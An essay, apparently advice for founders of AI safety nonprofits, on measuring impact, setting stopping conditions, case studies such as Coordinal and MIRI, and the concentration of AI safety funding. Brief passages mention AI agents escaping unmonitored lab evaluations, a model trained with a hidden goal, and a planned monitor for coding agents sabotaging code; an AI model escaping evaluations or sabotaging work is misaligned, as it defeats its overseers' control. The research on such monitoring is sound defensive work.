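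Research groups mostly report to their supporters in prose. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), for example, describes a company-wide risk assessment that let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR thought that repeating such assessments regularly was much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. Such a report is useful to a donor who wants to know what METR has learned. But a group that writes its own report also chooses which projects to feature, and has little reason to dwell on work that nobody used.

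An outside auditor could instead pick five projects at random from the group's past grant applications, compare what the group promised with what it did, and privately interview the people it says it influenced. This would take weeks per organisation, far longer than the 2025 attempt at a GiveWell for AI safety could spend on each.

### Whether the field has changed anything

In 2026 effective altruists had this argument about the field as a whole. It began when a former sceptic admitted to having wrongly dismissed people who worried about AI a decade earlier. Others replied that being right about how fast AI would progress is different from making AI safer.

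The sceptics argued that most of what the field takes credit for would have happened anyway. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before any AI safety nonprofit could, and the Pope and the United Nations might have spoken out simply because chatbots had become so capable. Australian campaigners may have helped bring about a national AI safety institute, but the government's statements about it mostly concern faked pornography and lost jobs. They also argued that labs had commercial reasons to fund interpretability research without any prompting, because companies want to understand their own products and their customers don't like black boxes.

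Defenders listed better-staffed government safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and training programmes that had brought talented people into the field. They pointed out that many of these people had accepted lower pay or less glamorous jobs, and that having a good institution several years earlier is valuable even if someone would have founded it eventually. Their best example was Redwood's early work on AI control, which one defender thought would prove fairly counterfactual on close inspection.

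In one experiment, teams tried to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only talk to the model failed. One sceptic compared the experiment to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, because the researchers had planted the goal themselves.

One participant noticed that the sceptics had asked whether the risk was lower, while nearly everything on the defenders' list was an intermediate step in a theory of change, used as a proxy for lower risk. A defender replied that AI hadn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is a fair answer, but it means the defenders' confidence is based more on the theory of change than on results.

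The Hugging Face incident is some evidence on the sceptics' claim about commercial incentives. OpenAI had strong safeguards on the products it sold, and it monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. It had no such monitoring on the evaluations the agents escaped from, where no customer would have noticed the difference. So commercial pressure had left a gap where a safety researcher would have wanted protection. But Redwood had been publishing research since 2023 on how labs could monitor models they use internally, and that hadn't closed the gap either.

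## Setting milestones and deciding when to change course or close

A nonprofit can continue for as long as donors believe in it, even if its work is making no progress, whereas a company that can't sell its product eventually runs out of money. In 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, received about $6.4 million. That December, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced that the research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI kept most of that research secret, so few donors could have noticed that it was failing.

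Founders who want to find out sooner have to set their own tests and decide in advance what to do if they fail one.

### What can stand in for sales

Early users are the closest thing an AI safety nonprofit has to customers. A group that builds a tool for lab engineers can see within a month or two whether the engineers keep using it. Regular use shows that the tool solves a problem they have, though that problem may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Low numbers are harder to interpret. The San Francisco co-founding sprint had almost no sign-ups after two days, and keesbrinkmans was afraid of flying there to an empty room. The programme filled up within days, but a rule to cancel with fewer than ten sign-ups would have ended it before then.

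Founders can test how well they understand their situation by making dated predictions, such as "70% that two labs will run our test by June." They find out in June whether they were right, and after twenty such forecasts they can check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Predictions work best on the early steps of a project. A founder who gives the whole project a 20% chance of success learns very little when it fails, because failure was the likelier outcome anyway. Predictions also cover only the questions a founder thought to ask.

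Results that other people can check are good for exposing self-deception. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (draganover and Robertson, 2026) describes a new London team that is trying to write documents that fully describe how an AI model behaves. Anyone can test a document by using it to predict what the model will do next. When a reader asked how the team would choose between two documents that predict equally well, the answer was that the simpler or more natural one is probably better. That is a matter of judgment, which the test can't settle.

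An outside board can ask questions that employees would rather avoid, since directors don't lose their salaries if the organisation closes. Formation Research began with a few unofficial trustees who met every quarter, which is an easy way to start. But a board mostly knows what the founder tells it, so directors learn more if they see the list of missed deadlines and can phone the users.

Founders can also write down the conditions under which they will stop. After a year of work, almost anybody can find a reason to continue, so the conditions have to be specific enough to leave little room for argument. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that everyone who worries about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in mid-2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, which is an instruction to sell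 a share if its price falls to a set level. Unlike a share price, though, this condition is hard to check, and Valentine admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* similarly challenges safety-minded AI companies that think they should shut down in some circumstances, but not yet, to specify those circumstances and how anyone would recognise them.

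### Whether academic review would help

AI safety groups mostly publish on their own websites, preprint servers or the forum LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that their ideas get too little scrutiny as a result. Funders and researchers in the field often live in the same few cities, work in the same buildings and are friends or partners, so they can mistake agreement for truth. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Other critics compare research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, to warn of what happens when a close-knit group wants to believe its results.

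The usual reply is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Overworked academics have ChatGPT review papers so often that the International Conference on Machine Learning, a major venue, has condemned the practice.

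Speed is a good reason to publish a result about a new model immediately, but a weaker one for ideas that a group has held for years. In a discussion of MIRI's strategy, one participant defended its preference for forum posts by saying that journals take ten to a hundred times as long as the press. Another replied that MIRI had held its main views for decades. David Krueger, a professor, collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. None of these reasons is about how long review takes, and the first is close to what the critics allege.

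A group can post a paper as soon as it is ready and also submit it for review, so a slow review does the group little harm beyond the time spent on writing. It could also pay two specialists from outside the field to spend a week looking for mistakes. Reviewers can catch bad statistics, exaggerated conclusions and neglected earlier work. They rarely ask whether a lab would use the result, and journal reviewers won't advise a founder to close the nonprofit.

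### A plan for the first year

Founders can spend too long choosing a project. In *How we spent our first two weeks as an independent AI safety*, a new research group says it probably kept too many ideas open for too long and ran too few experiments to learn which were feasible. Quarterly deadlines force founders to run these experiments early.

Suppose four researchers start on 1 January 2027 with $1 million for the year. They want to build a monitor that reads what an AI coding agent writes and does, and alerts a person if the agent seems to be sabotaging the code.

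| By | Measurable result | Stop if | What the group does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | The group reproduces a published monitor's results to within 5 percentage points. Three teams that use coding agents agree in writing to try a prototype | No team agrees, or a frontier lab is about to release an equivalent tool | Offers its staff and code to an existing group and returns the unspent money |
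| 30 June | Outsiders write 200 sabotage attempts that the group hasn't seen. With the same rate of false alarms, the monitor catches at least 20 percentage points more of them than the best public monitor | The gain is under 10 points | Publishes the test and the disappointing result, and allows itself six weeks to propose another project |
| 30 September | Two of the three teams run the monitor for a month without help. A researcher with no ties to the group reproduces the June result | No team is still using the monitor at the end of the month | Gives the code away and drops the tool, unless a team commits staff to fixing what put it off |
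| 31 December | On a frontier model released since June, the monitor still leads by 10 points. One team has changed a decision because of an alert | The lead has gone, or no team can name such a decision | Closes, using money it has kept back for three months' salaries |

The stopping conditions are deliberately lower than the targets. A gain of 14 points in June would miss the target without triggering a stop, so the board would have to decide what to do. With 200 attempts, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so a gain smaller than that could easily be luck.

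The group repeats the comparison in December because the models will have changed. If METR's latest trend continues, the length of tasks that AI can complete will grow about tenfold during the year, and the best monitor available in June may be obsolete by December.

The plan should also name who decides. If three of the five directors don't work for the group, the founders can't quietly move a deadline. If the group spends evenly, stopping in March would leave about $750,000 for other work, while stopping in December would leave almost nothing. The plan therefore starts with the questions about users and competitors, which are cheap to answer, even though researchers might prefer to start with the experiment.

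This plan wouldn't show whether a smarter model could learn to evade the monitor, or whether sabotaged code is a likely route to catastrophe. It also wouldn't suit a group working on mathematical theory, which may have nothing for users to try for several years.

### Coordinal

Ronak Mehta had finished a MATS research fellowship and was working as a machine learning engineer when Catalyze started its incubator in 2024. Mehta quit, joined the programme and chose a project by scoring options in a spreadsheet-style model. The project was a platform for automated safety research. A researcher would ask it to repeat a paper's experiment with some change, and AI agents would write the code, run the experiment and return a report. Mehta expected AI to speed up all research eventually and wanted safety research to benefit first.

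Mehta's first partnership, which began at Catalyze, ended in January 2025. Jacques Thibodeau then joined as co-founder. They spent much of the next six months writing grant applications, none of which succeeded. In April, Mehta met a funder again through a co-working space. The funder had turned them both down before, but Mehta spent about three hours writing them one email, which led to a $125,000 investment. By then Mehta was tired of debating whether Coordinal should be a nonprofit or a company, and set up a company in a day.

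The founders spent the money cautiously because they weren't sure whether they would change direction, whether Thibodeau, a Canadian, could work in the United States, or how much computing they would need before the next fundraising round. Over the summer they taught workshops on AI coding tools, which Mehta thought weren't very successful. In August they began building two products in parallel, and in September they joined a startup accelerator and tried a third, software for overseeing AI agents. There they found that investors mostly wanted security products. They split up in October.

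Mehta began working with another co-founder, Leo, in November and opened talks with Coefficient Giving in December. The partnership with Leo also ended, in late January 2026. Mehta speaks well of both co-founders and thinks both splits were right, but wishes they had happened sooner.

Meanwhile the frontier labs were overtaking Coordinal. Anthropic's Claude Code made an early version of Mehta's agent software redundant and later gained a feature much like Mehta's tool for managing several agents at once. Other companies released their own oversight tools.

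Mehta then made a final push on two fronts, one of which was RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. After 17 full runs, dozens of shorter ones and about $30,000 of computing, the average score, excluding outliers, had risen from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month. On six of the seven tasks, the agents reliably got real results without cheating. They scored well above the reference solution on only three of the seven. If the other four scored about 1, those three must have averaged about 2.5, so the gain was spread less evenly across tasks than the average suggests.

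Mehta was also working on the app. In mid-February Mehta showed it to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it because there were too many settings and the friend didn't know what to ask for. Mehta was burned out by then and decided to stop unless somebody funded the work.

Coefficient Giving was interested in an organisation that would automate the replication of research. Mehta sent it a one-year budget of $1 million for three engineers, the equivalent of about two full-time contractors, a half-time operations chief and $250,000 of computing. Coefficient Giving said no in April, citing too little research experience. Mehta had also shared the benchmark results with METR, which didn't clearly follow up, and then applied for a job there but didn't get past the work trial. Coordinal is now dormant.

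### Which of Coordinal's problems were specific to AI safety

Many of these mistakes could have happened at any software startup. Mehta was organising a company, doing research and running complicated cloud systems at the same time. The founders kept adding features and rarely showed anyone the product. About a year before the failed demonstration, a funder who saw an early version gave them the most important warning, telling Mehta to concentrate on improving the interface. Mehta responded by building a web app and the infrastructure behind it, although watching three researchers try the old version would have taken an afternoon.

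The benchmark could also have come earlier. Mehta's runs used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025, so Coordinal could have begun the same work that summer for about a quarter of its $125,000, and Mehta thinks it should have. When the results were ready, they didn't persuade either Coefficient Giving or METR, and newer models were already matching them.

Competition from large companies is also an ordinary danger for startups, but it affected Coordinal differently. If a startup loses its market to Google, its investors lose money. When Anthropic builds a better research tool, safety researchers get the tool anyway, so Coordinal's counterfactual impact disappears. Researchers trying to make AI more powerful get it too, so safety also loses the head start Mehta wanted for it. To detect this, the founders could have agreed to compare their software with the labs' tools every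 two months and to drop any part that a lab had matched.

The shortage of funders was more specific to the field. Any investor might reject a team for lack of experience, but a software founder can usually approach dozens of others. Mehta felt that a nonprofit of this kind had one large funder to convince, while companies had to become security businesses. The $125,000 was also less than it seemed, because over half would go on computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't pay two San Francisco salaries for more than six months. Mehta suspects that grants too small for the job can do net harm, because they let founders keep trying without giving them enough to succeed.

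That may be true of work with a high minimum cost, but a small sum can still pay for a decisive test, as $30,000 eventually did.

### AISafety.com

An earlier startup did have a paying customer, and this misled its founders. Elverlin's *Retrospective* describes how four people set out in 2021 to automate office work with OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Their clients would get cheaper administration, and the founders would get data for alignment research. They had noticed that GPT-3 failed at tasks that needed a sense of the larger goal. For example, if a customer asked for delivery by a date the company would narrowly miss, a human clerk might see the profit at stake and bend the rules, but the founders couldn't get GPT-3 to do so. They thought this might mean that language models in general couldn't reason strategically, which would affect how soon such models became dangerous.

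In November 2021 Elverlin gave the company a 20% chance of success. Elverlin put in about $55,000 and took no salary, and the Long-Term Future Fund added $50,000. Elverlin also kept the work as quiet as possible for fear of encouraging more powerful AI. This made it harder to find funders and customers, a difficulty specific to AI safety.

In spring 2022 a large company agreed to pay $1,300 a month for a preliminary project, and Elverlin became more confident. The client was very satisfied with the software, which checked Word documents. But the project produced none of the data the founders wanted. The later project that would have produced it had to be sold separately, and while the founders worked on that, the client's own automation department started a competing version. The manager responsible for buying the software delayed for a month, and Elverlin concluded correctly that the answer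 was no.

Two other problems became clear at about the same time. Microsoft was preparing to add language models to Office. GPT-4 also did well enough to suggest that the failures came from GPT-3's general weakness. There was probably no special gap in strategic reasoning to study. Elverlin ended the business in April 2023 after 18 months.

A reader suggested that the founders could have started by sorting the client's emails by hand, behind the scenes, to see whether the company would buy the service. Elverlin agreed that this might have worked and that they could plausibly have failed faster. The research theory was harder to test before GPT-4, but OpenAI already offered GPT-3 in several sizes. If the larger versions made fewer of these mistakes than the smaller ones, that would have been an early sign that the problem would go away.

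### Arcadia Impact's research team

Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that also runs research training, waited until funding for its new team was approved before it started hiring. It had already worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, when it applied for the institute's alignment funding. In the application, it promised to hire researchers who would work alongside the institute's alignment team. By June 2026, four months after the team began, it had eight people.

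The institute therefore gave it a funder and a likely user from the first day. Mehta had to start Coordinal without either, although Coordinal, like one of Arcadia's three projects, aims to automate alignment research. Arcadia's project is still difficult even with funding. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an effort to go through the logs of Arcadia's automated runs and classify their failures, because researchers need to know whether the results are correct and useful before they can rely on them.

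Arcadia also tested its candidates more thoroughly than Coordinal tested its co-founders. It paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal, and graded the proposals without seeing the names. Andrew Draganov, who led the hiring, thought this test and the references would have been about enough to judge research ability, and that interviews mostly helped show whether people would get on. He wouldn't publish the full test because the scores would be meaningless if applicants had prepared for it. Prospective co-founders could set each other a similar exercise, though they would learn little from it about how they would behave after six months without a grant.

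draganover and Robertson are careful not to claim that the team's culture is good, since it has only just started. Nor is there yet evidence that its research is. Dependence on one partner has risks too. Ten days after they published their lessons, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from the institute's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, to form a new nonprofit called Sequent. Arcadia may lose nothing by this, but a team in its position ought to know what it would do if the people it works with moved on.

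### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI has changed course several times and has said so publicly. According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky first looked into the problem, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. He could have tested the assumption at no expense by looking into the problem before founding the organisation.

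In 2017, MIRI began research that it hoped would lead to a new basis for AI, one easier to align than today's machine learning. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Yudkowsky and the executive director, Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in the research to make it their main work. Soares wrote that they had been moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. He didn't know whether the research had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory was wrong.

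An earlier test might have saved MIRI a year or two when it was spending over $5 million a year. In 2017 it could have named a small system or theorem that it expected to have by the end of 2018 if its approach was sound. Missing that deadline wouldn't have shown which of Soares's three explanations was right, but it would have raised the question sooner. MIRI's secrecy removed another check because, as a critic pointed out at the time, outsiders can't distinguish a group with valuable secrets from one that has failed to produce anything publishable.

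At the start of 2024, MIRI announced that it was making policy and public communication its priority and keeping a smaller research programme. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI made this change because it had grown "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week, and at a US Senate forum the majority leader asked attendees for their probability of doom.

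MIRI was surprised by how reasonably the public responded, which suggests that it hadn't tested this before. It could have asked a few hundred people questions before and after they read an article. The Existential Risk Observatory later measured the effect of the TIME article this way and found it fairly effective. But in 2017 the public might have been uninterested, because people hadn't yet used ChatGPT, so MIRI would have had to repeat the test every year or so.

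One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new strategy, arguing that research was still MIRI's main strength and that over the next one to three years MIRI would achieve more by influencing labs and scientists than by seeking regulation. Almost three years later, governments have not agreed to halt AI development. This counts only slightly against the strategy, because MIRI had said that policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed and that every other plan looked worse. When founders expect their plan to fail, its failure can't show that they chose badly, so they need earlier signs of progress to judge it by.

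MIRI has found such signs, but they are hard to assess. MIRI (2025) reported that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced them. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact confidently. It was still planning to hire someone to measure which arguments worked, nearly two years after making communication a priority. A reader of MIRI's appeal for donations asked which past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell.

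That appeal was itself a test of whether MIRI's old donors would support its new work. It raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target, including matching funds, and new donors gave 38% of the money from individuals. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Moskovitz alone gave more than about 350 other donors combined, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

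In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, with a film meant for cinemas and a website, *Do not accept*, that lists risks the public never agreed to. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the film neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would kill anyone, so it mostly persuades people that extinction is bad. Another reader thought the film was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies. MIRI could settle the disagreement cheaply by showing the film in some cities before others and polling people in both groups of cities.

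### When to persist

Research can look like a failure for years before it succeeds, and founders of weak groups can always claim that theirs will too. A rough calculation helps separate patience from stubbornness. Suppose an approach has a 20% chance of being sound, and a sound approach has a 25% chance each year of producing a clear success. The chance of success in the first year is 5%. After three years without a clear success, the chance that the approach is sound falls to about 10%, and the chance of success in the fourth year is 2.4%.

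If the founders could move to another project with a 3% chance a year of an equally valuable result, they should stay for three years and then leave. They can work this out before they start. The calculation doesn't include the three years they have already spent, though those years will certainly affect how they feel about leaving.

An intermediate milestone would let the group decide sooner, if missing it would be surprising for a sound approach. Suppose a sound approach has an 80% chance of solving a simplified version of the problem within a year, and an unsound one has no chance. If the group doesn't get that result within the year, the chance that its approach is sound falls from 20% to under 5%, and it can drop the approach two years earlier.

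The case for persistence is strongest when few others are attempting the same work. In *Returning to ARC*, the Alignment Research Center's incoming head acknowledges that there is a lot of urgent work but argues that the field undervalues ambitious theory. If everyone moved to whatever looked most urgent, nobody would finish five-year projects.

Others think five years is too long. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence in early 2028 and argues that most people in nontechnical safety work have plans that will produce results too late. Jurkovic wants them to lobby labs or governments for a slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Someone who shares that forecast has good reason to reconsider a slow project. But switching takes time. A team of course designers, for example, would need months to become competent lobbyists, and a founder who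 reorganises after every new forecast may never complete any project.

Loyalty makes it hard to close an organisation, even when the figures justify closing. Founders have often hired their friends, donors don't like to admit a mistake, and staff who joined to prevent a catastrophe may feel that leaving is desertion. An outside director can help by asking whether anyone would start the organisation today, with its present staff and money, if it didn't already exist.

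Closing doesn't have to waste the work. Timaeus's researchers took their work to a new organisation. Elverlin published the company's code, and Elverlin and Mehta both wrote frank accounts of what went wrong, which other founders can use. Staff need a few months' pay while they look for jobs, so a founder who waits until the money runs out can't close properly.

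## Raising money from a small number of funders

An AI safety nonprofit often depends on a handful of people for the money to finish its work or close properly. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants, and expected that they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year.

### How funders decide on a grant

At a large funder, one grantmaker usually investigates the proposal by reading the plan and budget, questioning the founder and talking to people who know the founder's work. The investigator then writes a recommendation, and a colleague approves or refuses the grant. Coefficient Giving has shortened the approval stage, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The funder may release the money in stages. As the grant runs out, the nonprofit reports on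 its work and asks for more money, and the funder goes through a similar process again.

Funders often approach founders first. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, and the UK-based Astralis Foundation doesn't take unsolicited requests. Only six of the bulletin's 13 funders accept general applications, and they expect to give about 8% of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving also runs open calls for some kinds of work, including Project Tailwind for new organisations. But it closed one call so that its staff could look for founders instead, even though searching takes far more of their time per dollar, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A founder who waits for a suitable application form may miss most of the money, and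 would do better to send grantmakers a prototype or a short plan early.

A grant resembles a sale because a grantmaker with a limited budget has compared the project with others and chosen to pay for it. But grantmakers usually decide before the work is done, so approval shows only that they found the proposal convincing. At renewal they can examine results, but the group usually reports those itself, and a grantmaker who recommended the first grant may be reluctant to call it a mistake.

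Approval is still some evidence that a project is good. Suppose one proposal in ten would do real good, and a grantmaker approves 60% of those and 20% of the rest. An approved proposal then has a 25% chance of doing good. Approval from a second, equally accurate grantmaker raises that chance to 50% if the second judges independently, but leaves it at 25% if the second approves only because the first did.

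### Why renewal starts so early

Suppose a group receives a 12-month grant on 1 January, and its funder takes six months to decide on a renewal. To avoid a gap in funding, the group has to apply by 1 July, so the funder judges it on half a year's work. If the founder spent January and February hiring, the application can describe only four months of research. If the founder also wants three months after a refusal to find other money or close the group properly, the group has to apply by 1 April, with one month of research to show.

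The general formula is:

Months of work a funder can judge = length of grant − decision time − time reserved in case of refusal − time spent setting up

In the example, the funder can judge 12 − 6 − 3 − 2 = 1 month of work. If it decided in one month instead of six, it could judge 6 months of work. If it still took six months but gave a two-year grant, it could judge 13. A founder who can negotiate only one of these should ask for the longer grant.

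Decision times vary enormously.

| Grant | Time taken | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | Decision on an application |
| Coefficient Giving, $10 million for a new institute | 12 days | First conversation to approval |
| BlueDot, $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects | About 4 weeks | Decision on an application |
| Coefficient Giving, $160 million for the research group Resolution | 6 weeks | First conversation to confirmation |
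| Transformative AI Fund, typically $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, but currently longer | The fund's stated response time |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls for training and events | Up to 3 months | Decision on an application |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round of 2026 | 23 weeks | Deadline to published recommendations |
| Schmidt Sciences, call on trustworthy AI | No awards announced after 24 weeks | Deadline to 1 November 2026 |

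The 12-day grant went to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to help set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving cites the grant as an example of how it now moves faster, especially when a grant is clearly good enough. An unknown founder may not get an answer as quickly. Coordinal's founder opened talks with Coefficient Giving in December and got a refusal in April.

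Fixed rounds add another delay, because a group can't apply whenever its money is running low. Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round closed on 22 April 2026 and the recommendations came out on 30 September, so a group that found out in May that it needed money by August had to look elsewhere.

### Who has the money

The bulletin lists what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Many of the figures are the compilers' best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another.

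| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 3% |
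| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 1% |
| BlueDot, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | About $7 million | $33 million | 2% |

The total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, and the three largest funders account for 78% of it. The field now depends less on Coefficient Giving, which accounted for about 72% of the 2025 total. But much of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which has no application route for AI safety work and by November hadn't published a list of its grants in this area. Excluding the Foundation, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is 62%.

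Manifund has also built Trace, a database of past grants. According to *Announcing Trace*, it records $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Coefficient Giving expects to give more than a third of that amount in 2026. Trace is incomplete, and Manifund's *Trace* page warns that some funders' totals are guesses. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic spending on the field at under $5 billion by mid-2026.

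There are also fewer independent donors than funders. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and the investor Jaan Tallinn supplied the rest. Both men are among the donors to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that shares applications among several donors. Even if a nonprofit has grants from all three organisations, a change in Moskovitz's finances could affect all of them.

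### The grants to Redwood and Resolution

Redwood Research relies heavily on Coefficient Giving. Stan reported a $36 million grant on 4 September 2026. A few days later, Coefficient Giving wrote that its staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. The two figures may refer to the same support, since $70 million over two years is about $35 million a year.

This money lets Redwood investigate a lab without charging it. But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so someone who disliked Redwood's findings about OpenAI could point out that the findings might benefit a rival. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. Similarly, Coefficient Giving by default gives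 its own shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

Resolution, formerly called Sequent, is the nonprofit that Timaeus joined. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution will use the money to automate part of its alignment theory research and to pay well above the usual nonprofit salary, though it can't match the equity that frontier labs offer. The grant is more than twice as large as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which supported 114 organisations.

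Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder. Resolution plans to raise money from a mix of sources once it has shown that its approach works. That order is reasonable for a group that needs to hire quickly, but it leaves Resolution exposed if Coefficient Giving loses confidence first. To replace $160 million, Resolution would need 40% of what funders outside the top three expect to give in 2026.

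### Money from Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. According to Pollard, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If AI safety got 5% of that, its funding would double from the 2026 level.

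Founders can't yet budget for donations from Anthropic's 5,300 employees, because many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering a longer wait than usual. Even after employees can sell, they may take years to choose recipients. Some will use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants later. US donors get the tax deduction when they pay into such a fund, and the law sets no deadline for passing the money on.

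Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety either. Donors may prefer global health or animal welfare, and the public benefit fund has other priorities. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund and said its safety research would continue inside the company. Anthropic also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so campaigners for stricter AI laws can expect little from it.

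More funding may become available. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching programme, and early hires could have their gifts matched three to one. Donors who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have less reason to delay giving. Coefficient Giving is expanding its grants partly so that organisations have time to hire and plan before the new money arrives.

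A founder who expands too early takes a risk that a large funder doesn't. Suppose a group has $2 million in the bank and spends $2 million a year. If it hires four people at $200,000 a year each because it expects donations, its runway (the time before its money runs out) falls from 12 months to less than 9. It could instead interview candidates and write a budget for twice its current size, but make offers only after a donor has signed an agreement.

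### When share prices fall

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz, Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and lab employees have much of their wealth in AI. Chen also asks how likely frontier labs are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter shared an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher, if anything.

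Having several donors doesn't protect a group from a crash that makes them all stop giving at once. Suppose it has four equal funders, each with an independent 20% chance of dropping it in a given year. The chance that all four drop it that year is 0.16%. If there is also a 10% chance of a crash in which they all stop giving, the chance of losing all four rises to about 10%.

AI safety lost a major donor in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave at least $20 million to AI safety projects in the first half of that year. FTX went bankrupt in November, and many groups had to return grant money.

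If AI share prices crash because progress has stalled, the crash might not matter much, because safety funding would also be worth less, as one of Chen's commenters suggested. But a lab can also lose its value because a rival overtakes it or, as Chen notes, because a government shuts it down in favour of another system. The danger could then be as great as before, while the money to reduce it had gone. *AI stocks could crash* adds that people who had warned about AI might look foolish after a crash, which would make policy work harder just as its funding fell.

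Nonprofits that scrutinise the labs face other risks besides a crash. Stan calls independent scrutiny of frontier AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget will rise and fall with the value of the companies it examines. A watchdog might also hesitate to publish bad news about a company whose shares fund its salaries. Suppose it receives $5 million a year from one lab's employees, who give a fixed percentage of their wealth. A report that cut the lab's share price by 1% would cost the watchdog only $50,000 a year. The bigger risk is that donors take the report personally and stop giving. The watchdog could limit how much it accepts from any one lab's staff, as an evaluator can limit its fees from a lab. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

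Cash reserves help a nonprofit get through an ordinary fall in donations. A group with 12 months of expenses in reserve can keep spending at the same rate for 24 months if its income halves. Reserves also give a founder time to replace a donor who objects to what the group has published.

### Safe bets and small grants

Founders have long complained that funders prefer safe projects and people with impressive credentials. The largest and fastest grants of 2026 partly support the complaint about credentials, since one went to a Fields medallist and another to a group of established researchers. Credentials are useful evidence when there is little else to go on. But a funder who relies on them will miss good founders without a track record, and won't find out, because unfunded projects produce no results.

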